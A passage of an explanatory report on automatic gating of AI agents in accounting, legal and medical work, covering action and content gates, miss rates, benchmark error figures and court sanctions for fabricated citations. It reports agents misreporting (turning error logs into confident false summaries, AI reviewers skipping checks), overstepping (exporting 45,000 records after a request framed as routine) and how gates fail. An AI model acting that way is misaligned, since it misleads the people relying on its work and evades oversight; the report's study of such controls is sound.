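# Automatic gating of AI agents in regulated filings, financial reconciliation, and medical and legal work

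## What gating is, and which work allows no silent errors

Automatic gating is the use of software to decide which of an AI agent's actions and outputs go ahead at once, which are stopped, and which wait for a person. It now matters in practice to regulated professions because agents draft court filings, renew prescriptions and reconcile accounts (match two records of the same money, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and explain every difference). Continuous human oversight of all this work becomes impractical at scale, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. Organisations therefore have to choose what their people review, and they increasingly leave that choice to software.

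### Agents, actions and gates

Definitions of an AI agent differ mainly over how much supervision it may have. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, reserves the term for systems that pursue goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and adapting as they go. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward a goal set by its user. This broader definition suits regulated work better because agents there usually have some supervision. A lawyer usually oversees a law firm's drafting agent, for example, and the dispute is about how closely.

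A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, which connect it to other software so that it can, for example, search a patient record, change the record or send a payment. An action is any use of a tool, and IMDA's framework separates actions that only read from those that write.

A gate stands between what an agent proposes and what takes effect. It can pass the proposal, block it, or escalate it, which means sending it to a person instead of passing it automatically. Programmers already use such gates every day. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes allow, deny and ask rules, which correspond to these three outcomes. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The program around the model enforces these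 rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents runs several such steps in sequence. Each step can decide a request, hand it to the next step, or send it to an approval function, where the developer can put a person.

Some gates are deterministic checks, meaning fixed rules or calculations that always give the same result for the same input. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one made of 174 text patterns, which returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang also tested language models as judges. Each judge reads the proposed action and returns one of the same four verdicts, but it may return a different verdict if it reads the same action again.

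A gate can also apply to a document or a data field. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that score each output's reliability from 0 to 1 and release the output only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, and in an office, a person then normally handles the case.

### An allowed action can carry a wrong figure

Suppose an agent doing a company's month-end bookkeeping proposes a journal entry, the record that moves an amount from one account to another. The supplier's invoice is for $14,500, but the agent swaps two digits and enters $41,500. A gate tests whether the agent may write to this ledger, whether the month is still open, whether both accounts exist, whether the amount is below the limit for entries without approval (say, $50,000), and whether debits equal credits. The entry passes every test. Debits equal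 credits because both sides carry the same wrong amount. The gate has worked correctly, because the agent had permission to post the entry.

This is an action gate, which tests whether the agent may take an action and whether the action is safe. The entry needed a content check, which tests whether a figure, citation, dose or statement is correct. Here, that would have meant opening the invoice. Permissions can be read from a settings file, but checking correctness requires the source document and sometimes an expert's reading of it.

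In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may access, the government contribution rates, the caps on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware acts as an action gate, comparing every action with these limits and blocking and logging any that fall outside them. This should stop a runaway payment, but the limits alone would not stop a $19 taxi receipt entered as $91 if $91 is under the cap and the total is under the ceiling.

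Content checks also have a gap, because they can miss actions that should not have been allowed. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a reconciliation agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. Every record may have been accurate, so a content check could have passed the export. The firm required no approval before the export and logged it only after the data had left. IMDA lists task accuracy and policy compliance as separate things to test before deployment. A product sold as gating agent actions may not check whether the figures are right.

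### Silent errors and escaped errors

Kotte begins with three errors: a model extracts the wrong drug from a clinical note, overlooks a liability clause in a contract, and copies the wrong account number from a company's filing. Each result looks correct. The drug exists, the account number has the right number of digits, and the contract summary reads just as smoothly without the liability clause. The model reports full confidence, and no later step flags anything. These are silent errors, which raise no warning when they arise, so work continues as if the output were right.

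An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches the court, regulator, ledger or patient. A silent error does not always escape. For example, a pharmacist can still catch it by comparing the prescription with the clinical note. An error that raises a warning still escapes if someone dismisses the warning.

Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents and coded 152 of them as failures that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or people. One involved a report, priced at A$440,000, that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department with the help of GPT-4o. The report contained fabricated academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found them after publication. The 152 cases cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur, because they come from two public repositories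 of known incidents, which cannot include errors that nobody has noticed.

The miss rate of a gate or a reviewer is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that it lets through. Correct work is not in the denominator, so passing 980 correct ledger lines does not improve a gate's miss rate. Of 560 actions that deserved a block, one of Yang's judges sent 47 to a human reviewer. These count as catches if the reviewer stops them, and as misses if the reviewer approves them or the organisation never appointed one. Counting them as misses raises the judge's miss rate by about 8 percentage points. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

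Much therefore depends on the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, as when a reviewer reads the clinical note, sees a different drug there and still approves the one on the screen. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement of the framework by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. As the agent's errors become rarer, the reviewer becomes less ready for the next one. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal, as when the reviewer never opens the note. Wang and colleagues list decay into rubber-stamping among the ways approval steps fail. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how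 quickly they respond.

### What "zero acceptable error" means

Bengio and colleagues point out that human professionals also make mistakes, and they find that no combination of methods yet ensures that AI is as reliable as critical domains require. "Zero acceptable error" therefore makes sense only as a requirement that no error goes unnoticed. A draft may contain errors if a check catches each one before anyone outside relies on the result, and if the system withholds anything it cannot verify.

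Kotte works out the minimum share of outputs a system must withhold to release no wrong ones. If 5 of every 100 outputs are wrong, the system has to withhold at least 5. It can stop at 5 if its reliability score ranks every wrong output below every right one. If the score is uninformative, it has to withhold everything.

In ordinary office work, the right amount of checking depends on how much time it takes and how much time errors waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this tradeoff with AI reviewers of AI drafts. An error that gets through loses 10 hours and a single lookup takes 3 minutes, so checking every line saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. Below that rate, a reviewer trying to save time checks nothing and accepts that an occasional error will get through. Almost all the AI reviewers in the experiment checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between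 the two near the break-even rate.

This calculation fits regulated filings, financial reconciliation, medicine and law badly, partly because the person who saves the 3 minutes is seldom the one who loses the 10 hours. Outsiders, such as an investor reading the accounts or a patient taking a drug, rely on the result without having seen the draft. People also find errors late, as when a missed liability clause goes unnoticed for years until somebody brings a claim. By then the effects are often hard to reverse. An accountant can correct a ledger entry, but money sent to the wrong account may be gone, and nobody can take back a dose. Wang and colleagues describe a small case in which an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place.

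Named people also have a legal duty of accuracy. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company certify its periodic reports. The lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry but need not be infallible, which fits the meaning of zero tolerance given above. An error is harder to defend if nobody looked for it than if an honest check missed it.

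### How many errors escape: a worked example

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 reconciliations, 20 contain an error, so the error rate *p* is 2%. A gate flags 90% of the errors (*g* = 0.9), and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the reconciliations he reviews (*r* = 0.8).

Suppose that he sees only the flagged cases. The gate flags 18 of the 20 errors and 2 go straight through. Of the 18 he catches 14.4 on average and misses 3.6. Together 5.6 errors escape, and as a share of all cases the escape rate is

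*p*(1 − *gr*) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.0056.

This arrangement stops an error only if the gate and the reviewer both succeed.

Now suppose that he reviews all 1,000 cases, and that every flag also leads to a correction that does not depend on him. For instance, a colleague redoes each flagged reconciliation from the bank statement without first seeing the agent's answer, a practice known as independent re-performance. If the colleague never fails, an error escapes only when the gate and the reviewer both miss it:

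*p*(1 − *g*)(1 − *r*) = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004.

That is 0.4 errors in 1,000 cases, one fourteenth of the earlier figure.

Without a gate, the reviewer would read all 1,000 files and miss 4 of the 20 errors. If he reads only the files the gate flags, 5.6 errors escape instead, but he opens only about 23 files, assuming four flags in five are real. The figure of 0.4 depends entirely on the separate route to correction. If he reads everything but the flags go only to him, and he is no better at catching errors in flagged files than in others, 4 errors escape, the same number as without the gate.

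*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the main US food-benefit programme, compares similar arrangements and also assumes that four in five flags are real. With AI detection set low, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors when people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when ordinary review also covered unflagged cases. When AI detected every error it could in principle detect, the counts were 21 and 27. In the combined arrangement, failed corrections were a bigger problem than missed flags, because nobody checked a flagged case again after the first reviewer had dealt with it. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the weak point is the same as in the arithmetic above.

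Both formulas assume that the gate and the reviewer miss errors independently, so the reviewer is as likely to catch an error that the gate would miss as any other error. This assumption failed for some of the pairs of gates that Yang measured.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about who or what should do the checking. Some hold that a qualified person must check every output and take responsibility for it. Others would save labour by having people review only the outputs that an automatic gate flags. Some prefer to rely on fixed rules and records that the agent cannot alter, and others would keep generative models, which compose new text or data, out of critical steps altogether. They disagree on three questions: whether people or automatic gates catch more errors, what distinguishes a real review from a formality, and whether anyone can show that the rate of escaped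 errors is close to zero.

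## How often AI systems make errors that nothing flags

All four views have to start from the same evidence about how often AI systems get professional work wrong. Most of it comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks measure the overall error rate better than the rate of silent errors, because they usually count a wrong answer the same whether or not the system gave a warning. Reports of real incidents provide some of the missing evidence about silent errors.

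### Errors that build up as an agent edits a document

An agent that keeps a client's books edits the same files many times, and its user may not compare each version with the one before. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated this kind of work with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that uses real documents they found online. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music.

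Testing such edits normally requires an expert to write out each correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with a second edit that reverses it. For example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category. In a fresh session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. The next pair of edits starts from the returned ledger, including any errors, and ten pairs make 20 interactions. The model also receives related files it does not need, such as the organisation's reimbursement policy, because office workers rarely receive only the files they need.

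A program then splits the returned document and the original into their parts and compares those, rather than comparing the text letter by letter. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't change it. A score of 100 means that all the content came back. Because the weights differ between fields, a score of 75 does not mean that exactly a quarter of the lines are wrong.

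Laban and colleagues wrote a separate document-comparison program for each field because general methods worked poorly. Even when they used GPT-5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, its ratings explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. This suggests that asking a general-purpose model whether anything important has changed may be a poor way for an office to catch corrupted files.

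The best three of the 19 models scored as follows. A large loss is a drop of at least 10 points within one pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most models reached it (17 of 19). Models did worse in fields such as earnings statements.

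A model's score after two interactions was weak evidence of its score after 20. GPT-5 fell from 91.5 to 48.3, while Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 91.1 to 64.1. A firm that tested both on a couple of edits before adopting one would have seen almost no difference between them.

The averages also make the decline look smoother than it was. In most rounds, each a pair of edits, the strong models returned the document almost intact, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage. If a run of ten rounds contains one such loss, a reviewer who inspects one round at random has a 90% chance of picking one without it, and may well conclude that the agent is reliable.

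Weaker models mostly dropped content, whereas the strongest models mostly kept it but introduced errors. In a ledger, a simple line count can detect a missing line but not an altered amount.

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full, which could introduce errors in any line. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a basic harness (the software through which a model acts) that let them read files, write files and run code, so they could change only the lines that needed changing. All four did worse with these tools, finishing about 6 points lower on average. GPT-5.4 finished at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. The models took in two to five times as much text when they used tools, and even GPT-5.4 rewrote files directly slightly more often than it edited them by running code.

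GPT-5.4 scored much lower with longer documents, finishing at 91.4 when they were about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9 when they were about 10,000. The main experiment used documents of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is a few pages, and many contracts and annual reports are far longer. In an extended test of 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still declining. Removing the unneeded files raised its score after 20 interactions to 77.8.

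It is debatable how far these numbers apply to a real office. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says the harness does not represent commercial systems built for a particular workflow. It says such systems can reduce the damage by verifying their own output and using specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for the reduction.

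The method can also undercount errors. If the model files a taxi fare under meals while splitting the ledger, merging the files back in date order can still restore the original perfectly, so the score doesn't reflect the mistake. In real accounting work, the auditor might receive the split files.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and models had improved quickly before then. GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished the same test with a score of 14.7. Models released after March may therefore do considerably better on DELEGATE-52, though tests of related skills still show frequent errors.

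In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), 12 models attempted 200 programming tasks that required only deleting code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding on 79.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Most of the models failed mainly by leaving in code that they should have deleted. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it had usually removed the right code but also deleted or changed something else. If a lawyer asked an agent to strike one clause from a contract, either mistake would be serious. The second would be harder to notice, because the lawyer would look first at the place where the clause used to be.

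*WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems that edit Microsoft Word documents. Many struggled with single edits, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document. The test documents were synthetic and the instructions tightly worded, so the scores do not predict accuracy on a real filing.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), however, strong models passed a text along a chain of six steps with instructions to preserve its content, and final recall on questions about the text was at least 0.973 out of 1, whichever format the models used. Repeated handling therefore does not ruin a document by itself. The damage requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that splitting, merging and classifying were harder than local changes to the wording. Reconciling accounts consists largely of sorting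 and combining records, so it is one of the harder tasks.

### Accounting and legal research

*Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do the accounting itself, which editing tests do not show. The benchmark is built from the working files of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and of financial institutions. The researchers used old emails and successive versions of spreadsheets to work out what employees had been trying to do, and experts spent over 700 hours annotating the results. The benchmark has 172 workflows, which contain 384 tasks and involve 1,710 spreadsheets, along with PDFs and other files. A single workflow may require an agent to find figures in several files, calculate with them and write a report.

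In *Finch*, human evaluators passed GPT-5.1 Pro on 66 of 172 workflows (38.4%), and the model spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each. An earlier abstract of the paper reports a pass rate of 25.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several more models, so these figures are more useful as a measure of how hard messy office files are than as a current error rate.

The October 2026 edition of DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* tests models as recent as Gemini 4 Argon. DualEntry sells AI accounting software, so this is a vendor's own test. It has 101 invented tasks in eight areas, and a program scores each answer against a fixed reference. Gemini 4 Argon tied for the highest overall score, 91.1%, but scored 83.3% on month-end close (adjusting and completing a month's accounts) and 75% on bank reconciliation.

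Month-end close and reconciliation have only 12 tasks each, so one task is worth 8.3 percentage points. Kimi K3 led on month-end close with 11 tasks correct (91.7%), one more than Gemini 4 Argon, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got all 12 reconciliations right. The rankings in each area could easily change with a different dozen tasks. The safer conclusion is that the model with the best overall score is not necessarily the best at the work a particular firm needs.

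In one of the month-end tasks, a company's customers owe it $250,000. It expects never to collect 3% of that, or $7,500, and has already set aside $4,500, so the correct entry adds $3,000. A model that left out the existing $4,500 would add the full $7,500, and the entry would still balance, like the one with the swapped digits.

DualEntry ran every task three times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least twice. Gemini 4 Argon passed 92 tasks but succeeded in all three runs on only 87 (86.1%). It failed one run on each of the other five, so a firm that tested the agent only once on such a task could easily have seen it succeed. An answer can also pass with mistakes in it, because it needs a score of only 0.8 out of 1 and some numerical answers may be off by 0.5%, or $1,250 on a balance of $250,000. DualEntry warns that a pass does not prove every accounting detail correct.

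Scores were lower in an earlier round. In a guest post, DualEntry's finance chief, Woosung Chun, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 79.2%, and that models that did reasonably well on accounting concepts often failed at reconciliation and month-end close. DualEntry cautions against combining results from incompatible versions of the test, so the rise from 79.2% to 91.1% may not be entirely due to better models. Chun argues that a 20% error rate is manageable if the model's output goes through fixed checks and human review before it reaches the books. He may be right, but his company sells software of this kind, so independent evidence would be useful.

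The figures for law are older. Specialised legal research tools hallucinated, meaning that they produced false or unsupported statements, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They did so even though they retrieve real documents before answering, which should keep them from inventing authorities. The article tested earlier versions of these tools, so current rates may be higher or lower. Court rulings about fabricated citations cannot provide a current rate because, as UNC Law Library points out, they cover only the people who got caught.

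An invented case is easy to expose because anyone who looks it up will fail to find it. UNC Law Library describes misstatements of what a real case decided as trickier. The citation leads to a real judgment, so a reviewer has to read that judgment to discover that it does not support the argument.

### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Regulated work usually joins many small results into one document, and a single wrong one can make the whole document wrong. If each entry is correct with probability *a*, and errors strike entries independently, then all *n* entries are correct with probability *a*ⁿ. For a ledger of 500 entries this gives:

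| Accuracy per entry | Average number of errors | Chance that all 500 entries are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99.998% | 0.01 | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of entries right would therefore almost never produce an error-free ledger of this size. To do so 99 times in 100, it could make only about one error per 50,000 entries. All the accounting scores above fall far short of that accuracy, although they measure whole tasks, which are harder than single entries.

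The calculation holds only if errors are independent, and real errors often cluster. Suppose instead that the agent works through the ledger in 50 files of ten entries, and that each file has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The average is still five wrong entries per ledger, but now about 61% of ledgers are clean (0.99⁵⁰) and the others contain at least ten errors each. The large, occasional losses in DELEGATE-52 look more like this second case. Clustering raises the share of documents that are correct, but it makes a run of clean ledgers less reassuring, because the next faulty one is likely to contain many errors.

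The DELEGATE-52 results depart from simple compounding in another way. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing 3.2% of its remaining score in every pair of edits, as it did in the first, it would have finished at about 72, but it finished at 80.9. Compounding an early error rate can therefore overstate the total damage, though it correctly predicts that damage accumulates.

Much public discussion of agents relies on time horizons, which set a far lower bar. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a success rate of 50% or 80%. Time horizons are useful for following progress, but an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks would complete all ten correctly only 11% of the time. A horizon of many hours at 50% success does not mean that an agent can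 work on a tax filing unsupervised for that long.

### How errors go unnoticed

A high error rate would be tolerable if the errors were flagged. The taxonomy by Wang and colleagues, which sorts reported incidents into 12 types of failure, helps explain why errors often go unflagged. They recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent worked alone for longer stretches.

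In 114 of the 152 undetected failures, a person was involved throughout. One of these was Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which contained invented references and an invented court quotation. The references looked real and the quotation read like a judge's words, so nothing in the text marked them as false. The client could have found the errors by looking up the sources, but a finished report from a large consulting firm gives the impression that somebody has already checked them.

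Wang and colleagues place 224 of their 695 incidents in a separate category, one of their largest, for cases in which people cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it. In some of these cases, the material looks as if someone checked it, but no one did. Online shoppers, for example, assume that a merchant wrote and vouched for a product listing, but Amazon created listings for independent shops by copying from their websites without the shops' knowledge, and some showed the wrong price or stock. People are likely to make the same assumption about signed accounts, where more is at stake.

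The remaining 38 undetected failures arose when the agent worked with more autonomy, where an error can pass into later steps without anyone reading the output in between. Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications, produced a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. An accounting agent could do similar damage by misreading one rule for classifying expenses and applying it to a year of transactions, and the consistency of the errors would make the result look more trustworthy.

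Agents can also turn a warning into a silent error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces 22 incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system. In four of them, the language model received error logs, outdated alerts or other stray text among its inputs and converted them into confident, false reports to the user. These included nonexistent software releases and invented instructions for repairing a computer. Four incidents in a single system are little evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism matters for gate design. Ordinary software that fails to read a bank's data usually stops or displays an error. A language model that receives the same error message as input may instead write a fluent summary of the account, and a gate that searches the summary for signs of failure will find none.

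## The view that a qualified person must check every output and answer for it

If a model can turn a failed data request into a fluent account summary, somebody has to compare the summary with the bank's own records. The oldest view is that a qualified person should check the work before it leaves the office and sign for it. Courts, bar associations and securities law all rely on some version of this arrangement. The argument for it is that a signature is a personal statement that the signer has checked the work, that a professional who delegates drafting to software remains responsible for the draft, and that liability gives the signer a reason to check.

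In ordinary office checking, the person who skips a lookup to save three minutes seldom bears the resulting loss. Liability shifts some of that loss back to them through a fine or suspension. It also needs no technical standard for AI, because the signer's duty is the same whichever tool produced the draft. A court can fine a lawyer or take away a licence, but it has no comparable way to penalize a program.

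### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Anyone who presents such a paper to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, that

- they are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as delay;
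- existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims;
- the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.

Presenting a paper includes relying on it later, so a lawyer who discovers a false citation and keeps relying on it can break the rule again. A judge who finds a breach may punish the lawyer, and ordinarily the firm too, but only as much as deterrence requires.

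The starting point for AI cases under this rule is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued the airline over a personal injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which he had mistaken for a kind of super search engine (Fortune, 2023). His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the citations and gave the court supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

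Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of what they told the court after the problem surfaced.

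The case also caused a small problem for anyone checking citations. Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his order as an example, and UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, at first loaded its full text and added links to the citations in it. Both removed the text within days, but until then a search could have returned passages from the fake opinion.

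Later decisions explain what a signer has to do. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), as summarised by the Maryland State Bar Association (MSBA), a federal appeals court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. In *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), a Massachusetts case in Charlotin's database, a supervising lawyer had reviewed the filings for style and grammar but had not checked the citations. He didn't know that his junior staff had used AI. The judge accepted that he had been honest but still fined him $2,000.

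Courts have also refused to let software check filings on a lawyer's behalf. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which the legal-data company Vaquill AI compiled from court orders, describes *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). In that case, a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. He admitted that he had not read the improved version before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and wrote that no filing should contain citations that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

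The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its advisory 2024 guidance on generative AI, is much more flexible than *Noland*. Under it, lawyers must carefully review any output they use in court so that they make no false statements, and managers must set clear policies and supervise their staff. But the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The association's ethics committee gives the example of software that summarises long contracts. A lawyer who has tested it by hand on a smaller set, and found the summaries accurate, does not necessarily have to read every contract. The opinion therefore allows a qualified person to answer for outputs that nobody has read.

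### Florida's rule on citations

On 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court made the duty to verify citations explicit in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). People who signed a filing in Florida's courts already represented that they had read it, that to the best of their knowledge, information and belief there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it for delay. Signers must now also represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The amendment took effect on 15 June and applies equally to lawyers and people who represent themselves. If that representation is false, the court may impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to be heard.

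The new statement is stricter than Rule 11 in one way, because the words about knowledge and belief apply to the good grounds but not to the authorities. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checked honestly and still missed a fake case has made a false representation, although the court may choose not to punish it. But the statement is also narrow, because it covers authorities and not facts. It's unclear whether a brief "accurately" cites a real case if it gives the right reference but misdescribes the ruling.

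Several of Florida's local courts had been requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The Florida Supreme Court forbade such requirements in a companion order because they differed from court to court. The signer therefore answers for whether the citations are right, but need not tell the court how the draft was written. Lawyers should obviously cite real cases, and a commentator in The Daily Record (2026), a New York legal newspaper, found it surreal to see this put in writing. But an explicit promise about citations is easier to enforce than a general one about good grounds, because an opponent can prove a breach just by looking up the case.

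### What chief executives and finance chiefs certify

Company accounts have a similar system of signatures. The US Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a listed company to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position in all material respects. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

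They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records accurate. They report that they have evaluated these controls, and they confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and about any fraud by people with an important role in the controls.

Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The same two people certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. Anyone who signs knowing this is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

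Neither section requires executives to check individual ledger entries, which would be impossible in a large company. They may rely on the staff who prepare the accounts and on tests of the controls, but not on figures they know to be wrong. Many also collect written certifications from division heads. Executives remain responsible for the controls, because they make the statement about the controls themselves. If a company lets an agent post journal entries, the agent becomes part of the system they certify. An executive who never asked whether anyone had tested the agent would probably find the statement about controls harder to defend than any single wrong entry.

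A conviction can be hard to get because so much depends on what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the same fraud.

Signing therefore commits a lawyer to reading each case in the brief, but it makes a finance chief responsible for a system in which other people, and increasingly software, do the reading. Only the lawyer's duty matches the view that a person must check every output.

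### The court record from 2024 to 2026

Charlotin's database gives some idea of how the lawyer's duty is working. Vaquill AI downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and counted the US entries that involve a lawyer:

| Year of decision | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The database's own listings fit these totals. They show 12 such cases from January to 24 November 2024 and 19 in the ten days from 20 to 29 May 2026, more than in the whole of 2024. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, uses the database to report 208 cases for 2025 and 256 for 2026 as of 27 July. The total for 2025 differs by one, perhaps because some entries involve more than one kind of person or because Charlotin revised an entry.

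These are counts of errors that courts caught, not an error rate. The database includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Many entries record only a warning. People who represented themselves account for 885 US entries and lawyers for 587. The database doesn't record how many filings each group made, so these counts don't show that lawyers are more careful.

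Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name the tool used. About half of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that banned ChatGPT but trusted its specialist research software would still be at risk.

Most of the lawyers work in small practices. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 of the US cases in 2025 and found that 50.4% of the firms involved were solo practices and another 39.5% were small firms. These shares suggest that in many cases the person who signed had few colleagues who could have read the brief. They do not prove that lawyers in small practices make more mistakes, because such practices are very common in the US.

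### Sullivan & Cromwell and three appeals

Large firms have made the same errors. In April 2026 the prestigious Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised by letter to a New York bankruptcy court for errors in an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) describes the letter, in which the partner Andrew Dietderich listed fabricated or incorrect citations, misquoted authorities and other mistakes. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had raised the errors, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

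Sullivan & Cromwell had rules for this, but Dietderich told the judge that the firm had not followed them or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm also admitted its standard review, a later check, had failed to detect the errors before filing, so the problem went beyond one person skipping a check.

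The motion also sought relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side has been heard. A judge who rules quickly on such a request has no opposing party to point out a false citation, and so depends even more than usual on the lawyer who signed the motion.

Federal appeals courts imposed several penalties in the first half of 2026. Vaquill AI read the orders, and three of them show different ways in which a signature can fail:

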